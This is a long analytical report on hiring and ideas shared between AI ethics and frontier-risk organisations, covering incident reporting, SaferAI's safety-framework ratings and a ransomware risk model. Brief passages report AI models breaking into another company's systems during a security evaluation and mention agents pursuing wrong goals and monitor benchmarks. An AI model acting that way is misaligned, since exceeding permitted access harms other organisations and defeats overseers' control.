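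Davies approaches the problem through political philosophy. His thesis title mentions capitalism as well as algorithms, and his research interests include Marxism. He also came to Ada from the Labour Party, where he had advised the shadow cabinet. He therefore did not move between the two fields, though his case shows that an idea can spread from one to the other without a new recruit bringing it. It is weaker evidence about Ada, because a doctorate reflects its author's interests and not necessarily the employer's.

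### Whether some subjects are easier to cross on

Harm from information threats, AI companions and disempowerment could build up through ordinary use by very large numbers of people. Researchers can study the early stages now with the surveys and interviews favoured in AI ethics, and the worst outcomes are serious enough to interest AI safety researchers. Much of the work also needs less engineering than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

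An especially wide mix of institutions has taken an interest in AI companions. AISI has funded a study of companion apps by the AI Accountability Lab, which Abeba Birhane leads at Trinity College Dublin. The researchers are examining whether the apps use deceptive design, how their conversations encourage emotional dependency, and what happens to users' data. In a policy brief on companions, the lab says it has discussed the policy implications with institutions including Ada. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has also published a discussion paper on the subject, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). But none of this required anyone to change jobs, and organisations in the two fields may study the same subject without having a reason to hire from each other.

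These three subjects also stand out partly because they come from the careers of people who had already crossed from one side to the other in some way. A fair test would include the researchers, probably a great many, who study disinformation or companions and have always stayed on one side.

Monitoring AI after its release is a counterexample, because it is a more technical subject and people from both fields have worked on it together. Stein and Dunlop (2024) thanked Bernardi for his input on *Safe beyond sale*, a June 2024 article for Ada. Four months later, he joined them as a co-author of *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024). In it, they urge governments to collect information on where companies build AI into products, how people use it and what goes wrong, and then to connect these three kinds of information.

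The same records would be useful to both AI ethics and frontier-risk researchers. Data on use might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, so one biased model could lead many of them to reject the same applicant. Data on how often AI systems use other software would help governments judge how far those systems could act on their own. Stein and Dunlop also see a danger in monitoring, because a government that scanned people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom.

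Jones's career shows that model evaluation is another counterexample. People can work together on evaluation and monitoring without first agreeing which risks matter most. Merlin Stein, the lead author on the 2024 monitoring proposal, later worked on monitoring at AISI, where he put part of the proposal into practice by counting the tools available to AI agents.

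## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and its recruits from Cambridge and government

The people known to have worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience came from universities and government, and none came from a harms-focused organisation. One of the government departments they came from has also supplied staff to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### Who has worked on AI there

Jess Whittlestone has a doctorate in behavioural science and once worked at the Behavioural Insights Team, advising government departments on data and evidence, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jess Whittlestone* page. She turned to AI policy in 2018. At Cambridge she was a senior research fellow at both the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and deputy director of a programme that spanned the two. She also advised two government bodies,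 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI.

In March 2022 she became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. She was one of its first two recruits, according to the centre's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. The other, Gabriella Overödder, had run Effective Altruism Sweden.

Whittlestone had already written with both founders. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, has eleven authors, including all three of them and Cassidy Nelson, who was running biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience by May 2024. The report appears on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer* page. Joint work like this helps a small employer judge a candidate unusually well, and people at harms-focused organisations probably have fewer chances to do it.

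Tommy Shaffer Shane came to the Centre from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He led a team there that ran a £10 million programme to develop AI techniques for analysing disinformation that affected national security, according to *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, a profile by the American security think tank CNAS. He also assessed the risks that frontier AI poses to epistemic security. His doctoral research at King's College London is about how to monitor AI incidents and act on them. Elliot Jones also worked on disinformation, at Demos, but then went to Ada, a different kind of organisation from the Centre.

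Hamish Hobbs is now the centre's director of AI policy, according to GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* page. He was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks, and has advised the Australian prime minister and the UK's Office for AI. He also worked on extreme risks inside the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, while employed by Longview, according to Longview's *Hamish Hobbs* page. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* page still lists her as head of AI policy. Both posts could exist, but her page is probably out of date, so her present role is uncertain.

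All three biographies name earlier employers, none of them a harms-focused organisation, so the count is 0 in 3. Ben Robinson was an AI policy manager in May 2024, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave only his name and title, so the share including him could be 0 in 4 or 1 in 4. The count spans several years, because Hobbs was not yet on the 2024 list, and the centre has hired many more staff since then.

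The result also depends on how one classifies the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. If it were classified as a harms-focused organisation, Whittlestone's career would count as a direct move. That would be questionable, because she worked at the existential risk centre at the same time.

### Government as a common employer

Ada has also recruited from government. Michael Birtwistle, who objected to AISI's narrower remit in 2025, had led regulatory work at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He also wrote its *AI Barometer* and had earlier worked on civil justice at the Law Society, according to *Michael Birtwistle*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Nuala Polo, Ada's UK public policy lead, was DSIT's lead on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and showing that they deserve trust. She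 also represented the UK in an OECD working party on AI governance, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *Nuala Polo* page.

| Government body | Ada Lovelace Institute staff | Centre for Long-Term Resilience staff |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Birtwistle led its regulatory work | Whittlestone advised it from Cambridge |
| DSIT | Polo led on AI assurance | Shaffer Shane led a disinformation programme |
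| Office for AI | None known | Hobbs worked as an adviser; Whittlestone advised it from Cambridge |

DSIT is the only body in the table known to have employed people from both organisations. Polo and Shaffer Shane may not have known each other, and their jobs there were quite different. Polo's was close to the work she does at Ada, and Shaffer Shane's combined national security with frontier AI. People may specialise inside government and then leave for whichever organisation is closest to their speciality. If so, a shared employer mixes the two fields less than the table suggests.

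Still, all of them have seen how officials handle a proposal from outside. They are likely to know which department is responsible for a problem, what it can do without a new law, and when it is too late to influence a decision. Neither organisation can make policy itself, so this knowledge is about equally useful to both.

### The two Cambridge centres

Cambridge could prepare people for either kind of organisation because its existential risk centre helped create a second centre with wider interests. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave the university £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had worked on the proposal. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*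 that the new centre would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core but also consider nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons.

The grant would pay for about ten postdoctoral posts in various disciplines, at Cambridge and at partner universities in Oxford, London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped ten years of funding would help make this a field where talented people could expect lasting careers. A researcher with such a post could study biased algorithms one year and loss of control the next without changing employer, which would be harder at a think tank with a fixed mission.

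Both centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in November 2023, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute also teaches master's and doctoral students, so they can encounter both sets of ideas before their first job.

Whittlestone and Elizabeth Seger both went from Cambridge to frontier-risk organisations. Whittlestone joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Seger, whose Cambridge doctorate was about trust in healthcare AI, joined GovAI. There is stronger evidence that Cambridge researchers could have joined either AI ethics or frontier-risk organisations than that they went to both.

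### Three papers on closing the gap

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the two centres and elsewhere wrote three papers about the division between "near-term" and "long-term" work on AI, which roughly matched the division between AI ethics and AI safety.

In their two-page comment *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division between these concerns a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could affect what happens later, and that people working on present problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

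This bargain offers less to AI ethics researchers than to AI safety researchers. Safety researchers would gain some influence over the future, which is what they wanted. Ethics researchers would gain forecasts, which are little help to someone contesting last month's decision about their benefits. Forecasts would be more useful to a regulator deciding which systems to examine next.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to express four different things:

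- whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced
- whether its effects on society are immediate or distant
- whether those effects are well understood or speculative
- whether research should give priority to especially large effects

Each is a matter of degree, and the answers can differ for the same issue. Police already use face recognition, for example, but it could affect what people expect of public life for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting cases like this, in which current systems have lasting effects. They asked whether injustices from today's algorithms might make inequality irreversible, and how AI's need for data might change ideas of privacy.

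Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels lead people to talk past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on their arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

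Prunkl and Whittlestone advised saying exactly what one means, stating one's assumptions and trying to understand other people's. This would prevent some pointless arguments but not the main one. They acknowledge a tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones, and suggest that it may be central to the divide. An organisation that can afford one more researcher still has to choose between the two. The pair's best examples of neglected work are also questions rather than findings, so a sceptic could accept all four distinctions and still doubt that today's biased algorithms will matter in fifty years.

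*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, proposed studying what AI might do in the next five to fifteen years as a compromise. It relied on the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and hard to change once they are obvious. Between those two stages, there might be time to act on reasonable evidence. The essay acknowledged that this period is difficult to study because existing methods for exploring the future draw on either deep expertise or a wide range of people, and none is well suited to combining them. AI safety tends to have the expertise, and AI ethics has more practice at involving the public.

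In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) focus more on getting past the disagreement than on understanding it. They borrow a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their precedents include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

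They suggested four areas where both groups might support the same policies: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from hidden manipulation. On manipulation, one group might worry about companies exploiting people's data now, and the other about a future government using AI to make its values permanent. Both could support a law restricting manipulative tools.

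Stix and Maas think a united community has more influence on policy, and offer three historical cases. A public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Drexler and Smalley left nanotechnology with a reputation for division. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 arms control treaty. Three chosen cases cannot establish a general rule, and the scientists who opposed missile defences shared a goal from the start, so their success is weak evidence about people who disagree on the main danger.

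Stix and Maas also acknowledge that an agreement without shared reasons may break down when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may settle on a term as vague as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and hides their disagreement.

None of the three papers had an author from an organisation like Ada or AlgorithmWatch. Stix was at Eindhoven University of Technology and coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. Prunkl was at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Maas was at Cambridge's existential risk centre. So the proposals came more from AI safety and from academics working between the fields than from people campaigning against present harms.

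### What became of the proposals

Scholars are still trying to bring the two fields together, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists several attempts from 2023 onwards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that few papers in either field discuss the other's positions. They think researchers should start with shared problems, but they doubt that uniting the two communities is always possible or even desirable, because the fields have different priorities and funders, and because researchers may discover more by pursuing separate lines of work than by merging them.

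Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe "compartmentalised coexistence", an arrangement very like the one Stix and Maas wanted. Groups divide up the work and present a united front to regulators without trying to resolve their deeper differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh agree that this can build broad coalitions. But nobody may take responsibility for problems that fall between the fields, and each field may rediscover what the other already knows.

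Before the AI summit that the UK hosted in 2023, Whittlestone encouraged government officials to involve AI ethics experts. She told TIME that many remedies, including more oversight and scrutiny of technology companies, were common to AI ethics problems and frontier risks.

Counting research papers is a poor test of Stix and Maas's idea, which was about policy. A better test is to look for a policy that both sides request for their own reasons, and at least one exists.

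### Incident reporting as a worked example

Shortly before the general election of July 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for a British system of AI incident reporting, according to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring*. Shaffer Shane, whose doctoral research is on the same subject, wrote the report. Pilots and doctors already report accidents so that others can learn from them, but Shaffer Shane argued in *AI incident reporting* that nobody in government had a comparable picture of how AI was going wrong. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and he did not want ministers to depend on the news to learn about future incidents.

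He listed four kinds of incident that DSIT might miss:

| Kind of incident | Examples |
|---|---|
| Failures of highly capable general-purpose models | Discrimination; AI agents that pursue the wrong goals |
| Failures of AI in public services | Wrongly stopping someone's benefits; misjudging students' exams |
| Deliberate misuse | Disinformation campaigns; development of biological weapons |
| Harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists | Manipulation; dangerous advice, as when a chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023 |

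The Ada Lovelace Institute could have published much of this work. While at the institute, Jones wrote about the failure of the 2020 A-level grading algorithm, and the institute later published Jamie Bernardi's article on AI companions. Only weapons and misaligned agents are distinctively AI safety subjects.

Shaffer Shane's first recommendation also concerns a present harm. He wanted the government to report incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by expanding the standard it already uses to publish details of its algorithms. The reports would go to a government body and possibly to the public. He also wanted DSIT to ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and to build a team that could investigate incidents. The team might have a pilot database, which might eventually collect reports from every UK regulator.

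A frontier-risk organisation has its own reason to want such a reporting system, because small failures may be signs of larger ones to come. Shaffer Shane wanted AISI and the government's central AI risk team to use the reports when assessing future dangers. The person whose benefits stopped cares more about getting the money back, which a reporting system does not guarantee.

The proposal is a good guide to what a junior analyst at the centre would learn. According to a job advert that Jobijoba reposted, the AI policy unit develops recommendations for reducing extreme risks and then argues for them. For incident reporting, that meant finding out which regulators already collect reports, borrowing a method from aviation and medicine, and naming the department that should act. The analyst would also learn to start with something easy. Shaffer Shane called reporting on the government's own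 AI "low-hanging fruit" because it could build on an existing standard.

Outside support helps too. A partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean backed the idea, arguing that investors want certainty, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. Little of this work requires programming, so someone from Ada's policy team could probably do it well, though they would have to learn more about frontier models and biological weapons.

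Such a system would catch obvious incidents, such as a chatbot giving lethal advice, more easily than discrimination, which is often visible only across thousands of decisions. People rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved, and departments have little incentive to report their own mistakes. A reporting system would therefore also need audits to find patterns that individual complaints don't reveal.

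Two years later, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group included both measures in *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), which lists mandatory incident reporting next to periodic audits in a chapter on aligning AI with human rights. The centre had reached much the same policy out of concern about extreme risks. This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, although there is no sign that the two organisations coordinated, and neither had to hire from the other.

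The centre's later work on incidents moved towards emergencies. In September 2025 it published a report on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. A faulty benefits system would fit much less naturally in that report than in the 2024 one.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for incident reporting. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. Developers then found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They were responding to a new regulation in New York State and want independent reporting to cover open models and AI agents as well as the leading companies' systems. In June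 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting duty limited to the largest developers could easily miss such an attack.

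## SaferAI and its recruits from labour policy, industry and student groups

The people known to have shaped SaferAI had more varied backgrounds than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's AI policy staff, and one had spent five years researching labour and inequality. None of their published biographies lists a job at a harms-focused organisation.

### Who works there

Siméon Campos, the founder, worked for a year on a language-model start-up in 2021, according to the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos* page. He also co-founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that trained hundreds of students. The Foresight Institute calls this training in AI safety, but his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, calls it training in "responsible AI", a phrase that people in AI ethics also use. Such labels don't reliably show which field someone came from. He moved to the board after April 2025, when a Singapore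 conference's page, *Siméon Campos*, still listed him as executive director.

Henry Papadatos, the managing director, previously did technical research on language models at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. At SaferAI he led the development of its ratings of AI companies, according to *Henry Papadatos*.

Chloé Touzet, the head of policy, has the background closest to AI ethics. She spent five years at the OECD studying labour, AI and inequalities, according to the European Forum Alpbach's *Chloe Touzet* page. An OECD profile, *Chloé Touzet*, describes her Oxford doctorate on why governments use particular tax measures to help people on low incomes, and how this affects what recipients and taxpayers want from public spending. The OECD is neither an AI ethics nor a frontier-risk organisation, so Touzet did not move between the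 two, though a harms-focused organisation could easily have hired someone with her record.

Cornelia Kutterer is a part-time senior policy fellow at SaferAI. Her main job is chief legal officer of Scrydon, a start-up working on AI agents (Lexxion, *Cornelia Kutterer, LL.M*). She spent 15 years at Microsoft, where she worked on responsible technology and competition policy (OECD profile, *Cornelia Kutterer*). Before that she led the legal department of BEUC, the European consumer organisation (IAPP, *Cornelia Kutterer*). BEUC defends people against companies, as many harms-focused organisations do, but AI is only one of its subjects, so it belongs to neither group, like Demos.

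The count for SaferAI is therefore 0 in 4, or 0 in 3 without Kutterer, who is only a part-time adviser. If BEUC counted as a harms-focused organisation, hers would be an indirect move and the count would be 1 in 4. At least eight other people work at SaferAI or did recently. Most appear only as names on its research papers, so someone among them could have come from a harms-focused organisation.

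In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a frontier-risk organisation in Paris, where he directs a team of seven. He also founded ML4Good, an AI safety training programme that has run more than 20 times around the world, according to his *CV* (Segerie, 2026). CeSIA does some technical research, including benchmarks for systems that monitor AI models, and has advised popular French YouTubers, one of whose videos reached three million views.

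Founders who teach probably get to know many potential recruits through their courses. This would help a tiny organisation find staff who already understand AI safety, but the founders would rarely meet someone from AlgorithmWatch this way. Segerie also has an official role evaluating the risk of harmful manipulation for the EU's code of practice, and he might well meet people from AI ethics through that work.

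### Rating the companies

Much of what a researcher learns at SaferAI comes from its ratings. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had kept this promise.

They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One requires a company to state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. For each criterion, the researcher looks for a relevant passage in the company's framework and gives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible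 standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

Two more researchers then check all the scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes its reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations and suggested improvements, so a company can dispute specific points.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet that appears to use SaferAI's criteria, weights some criteria more heavily than others. Anthropic scored 50% for covering known risks and 10% for justifying the risks it left out. These counted equally, so its score for known risks was 30%, which counted for 40% of its risk identification score.

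The four main dimensions have equal weight. The table compares Anthropic with the median company and with an imaginary company that, for each criterion, copied the best practice found anywhere.

| Dimension | What the company should explain | Anthropic | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which risks exist, how it looks for new ones and how they could cause harm | 26% | 16% | 47% |
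| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and which measurements would trigger action | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it uses and how it checks them | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what it publishes | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 34% | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic's four scores average 34%, the highest result, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%. Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic did best on governance, partly because it was the only company to document a post similar to an executive risk officer. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

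The 34% applies to a policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the new policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. That might improve Anthropic's governance score, but the rest of the policy has changed too.

A high score is weak evidence that a company is safe. Stelling and colleagues check whether a company has made a commitment, and they acknowledge that a company could set a danger threshold far too high and still score well. A company could also break its commitments, and they point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI discloses this, but an outside assessor's score for G42 would be more convincing.

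The ratings help show which companies have promised little, and Stelling and colleagues hope that public comparison will push those companies to improve. The July 2025 round attracted press coverage, including Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

None of SaferAI's four dimensions covers harm that AI is already doing, so a company could score well without mentioning discrimination, a concern in AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by contrast, grades current harms separately. Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in that index. SaferAI could not rate Mistral in 2025 because the company had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

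### Turning a threat into a number

A framework may commit a company to testing whether its model can hack, but that does not reveal how much damage hackers would do with it. SaferAI's researchers use risk modelling to estimate this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a process in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to study.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
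3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose tests that measure the relevant abilities of AI models.
5. Estimate how a model with those abilities would change each part.
6. Combine the estimates.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this to nine kinds of cyber attack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

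To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminals and groups who use other people's ransomware in return for a share of the profits. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 80 of those gangs attacked companies of this size, and that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data. About 10 of the 32 would get in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software. Some figures come from industry reports and others are little more than reasonable guesses, so they gave a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

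They estimated that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has several steps, including getting in, gaining administrator rights, moving through the network, copying the files and encrypting them. The probability for each step assumes that the previous one worked. They estimated the chance of success at 90% for collecting the files, 90% for controlling the malware from outside and 80% for encrypting the data. The chance of all three succeeding is 65%, and the chance of every step in the attempt succeeding is 6.4%.

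A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The annual damage without AI is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

This amounts to 128 successful attacks a year.

Next, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each part would change if the gangs had an AI model that could solve particular hacking exercises. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Then they discussed their reasons at a workshop and estimated again. For example, some thought AI would bring in new gangs, while others argued that newcomers mainly lack money and a criminal reputation, which AI can't supply.

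This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only the one scenario. Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five different experts for all nine scenarios. Its probabilities were usually close to those of the human experts, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower.

Finally, a computer drew values from the estimates thousands of times to show the spread of possible results. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. For the ransomware gangs, the middle 90% of results from the simulated experts' estimates ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion in damage a year.

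Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They defend publishing them because critics can then say which estimate is wrong, which is hard when a company calls a risk "significant". This is a good reason to publish, but a range this wide would be little help to a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. The risk model may be more useful for comparing the steps in an attack and deciding where better defences would help most.

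### Comparing this with an impact assessment

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption. Touzet, who co-wrote the methodology paper, worked on closely related problems at the OECD.

Impact assessment, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's subjects, usually concerns a particular system and the people it will affect. If a council wanted to use AI to decide who gets priority for social housing, an assessor from a harms-focused organisation would first work out who is affected, including people whom the new application form might put off applying. Then they would find out whether the council had asked tenants, disabled applicants and its own housing officers, and whether it had changed anything as a result. They would also check what a rejected applicant can do, and whether an appeal would be answered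 soon enough to help.

A risk modeller could estimate the number of mistakes. If the council wrongly rejected 3% of 10,000 applicants a year, there would be 300 victims. But if 1,000 of the applicants are disabled and receive 150 of the wrongful rejections, their error rate is 15%, compared with less than 2% for everyone else. The total of 300 doesn't show this, and the council could reduce it to 200 without helping any disabled applicants. The modeller could estimate the risk for each group but would need to know which groups to separate, and the people affected may be the first to notice the difference.

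Choosing a common unit raises a similar problem. Murray and colleagues convert all harm into dollars, although they acknowledge that cyber attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. An attack that closes a clinic may therefore be counted as about as harmful as one that closes a warehouse.

The assessor would have a harder time with the ransomware gangs, whose future victims nobody can identify yet. The gangs will not answer questions, and the company whose AI they used may owe the victims nothing. A rough chain of probabilities is more useful here than interviews, even if several of the probabilities are guesses.

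### Which skills would transfer

Someone from a harms-focused organisation would probably find the ratings work easiest to learn. Researchers who audit algorithms or examine companies' claims already know how to tell a firm commitment from a vague one. The governance criteria need little knowledge of biology or hacking, and some cover familiar problems, such as involving internal auditors, on which seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Experience of running interviews and workshops would also help with expert estimates, since someone has to draw out the experts' reasons.

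SaferAI's work on technical standards needs a similar mix of policy and technical knowledge. James Gealy, who leads this work, is co-leading a European standard on AI risk management and editing an international specification on testing language models, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* page. A newcomer from AI ethics could help word a standard well before they could judge every test in it.

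Risk modelling would take longer to learn, because the newcomer would need to understand conditional probability, ways of expressing uncertainty, and enough about cyber attacks to recognise an implausible estimate. Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. A generalist would probably have missed them. Some people in AI ethics might object to deriving precise numbers from such poor data, although the wide ranges partly address this concern.

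A SaferAI researcher moving the other way would have to learn about discrimination law, appeals and how errors differ between groups. They would also need practice interviewing people who have good reason to distrust institutions. SaferAI chose the nine experts for their knowledge of cybersecurity, but an impact assessor would also want to hear from employees who lost wages while their company's systems were down. Touzet's doctoral research considered what both recipients of public support and taxpayers wanted, which would be better preparation for this work than building risk models.

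## AlgorithmWatch: its training, its staff and its view of long-term risk

AlgorithmWatch distrusts the kind of estimates SaferAI's risk modellers make. In September 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) set out its position on long-term risk. Müller runs AlgorithmWatch's Swiss organisation, and Spielkamp is one of AlgorithmWatch's founders. The paper harshly criticises some of the ideas behind AI safety but accepts more of them than one might expect.

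### What AlgorithmWatch accepts

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously. It objects to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, as the only thing that matters when highly capable models already need governing. Loi and colleagues agree that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. In a note, they even say that Anthropic and OpenAI are right to prioritise testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is a core part of AI safety.

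They criticise effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our actions' effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They share effective altruism's interest in evidence and longtermism's concern for the future, but think both go wrong when applied to AI's effects on society and politics.

Frontier-risk organisations could fairly say that few of them focus only on AGI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on pandemics, and SaferAI's ransomware model concerns AI that criminals could use today.

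### Is AGI inevitable?

Loi and colleagues first criticise technological determinism, the assumption that technology will develop in a certain way whatever people decide. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying his company knows how to build AGI. They also quote the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who write that the useful mental work done by AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year.

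Loi and colleagues think a guess about the future becomes a fixed assumption behind every policy. Optimists expect AGI to solve problems such as climate change, and pessimists expect it to threaten human survival. Either way, they argue, public debate turns to how to align superintelligence with human values, and people stop asking which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits.

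This is a reasonable complaint about some research funding. The UK's Alignment Project, one of the paper's examples, supports work on controlling future systems because today's methods will probably be inadequate for them. Such a programme can be useful even if nobody has asked whether those systems should exist.

"Pessimistic determinism" is a poor description of people who want to stop AGI from being built. One of the paper's examples is a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, calls for shutting AI development down. That call would make little sense if AGI were inevitable. The pause letter of the same year was also based on the assumption that laboratories could stop.

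One problem is that Loi and colleagues treat enthusiasts for rapid AI development as very similar to longtermists, sharing their interest in the future but more optimistic about it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) separates people who emphasise catastrophic AGI from people who want AI unleashed. The two groups disagree about whether to slow down, which is the question that matters most to a regulator.

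No frontier-risk organisation is known to have answered the AlgorithmWatch paper directly. The closest response is AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which replies to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Loi and colleagues cite the pair's doubts about estimates of existential risk. Among other things, the reply disputes treating "speculative risk" as a separate category with lower priority. AlgorithmWatch's own work provides a good argument for that objection. Sexualised deepfakes of schoolchildren were a speculative harm until people started making them, and regulators who waited for victims acted late.

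### Numbers that outweigh everything else

Longtermists often compare actions by expected value, which is the good an action might do multiplied by the probability that it will. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people might live in the future. The measure would save a million lives on average, more than a hospital that is certain to save 10,000. But nobody can measure whether the true reduction is one in a million or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the average falls to 1,000 lives, fewer than the hospital would save.

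Loi and colleagues call this false precision. Probabilities for a coin come from repeated trials, whereas those for AGI come from expert opinion about something that has never happened. They also suspect that the calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from coordinating and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues find this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention. They acknowledge that establishing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

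Loi and colleagues' criticism of very large numbers is strong, but the rest of their argument is less convincing. When they call two routes to collapse comparably plausible, they are also making a subjective estimate of probability, just without a number. Governments have to make decisions about unprecedented events, and SaferAI's defence of publishing rough numbers applies here too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include AI-enabled autocracy among their main concerns, as Loi and colleagues mention in a note, so at least some longtermists worry about political institutions.

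Someone who cares only about the roughly eight billion people alive today, and not about trillions of future people, would also have reason to take the risk of extinction seriously. Lowering the chance that all eight billion die by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average, though the 0.1 is still a guess.

SaferAI's ransomware model escapes half of the objection, since it relies on subjective estimates but leaves future generations out.

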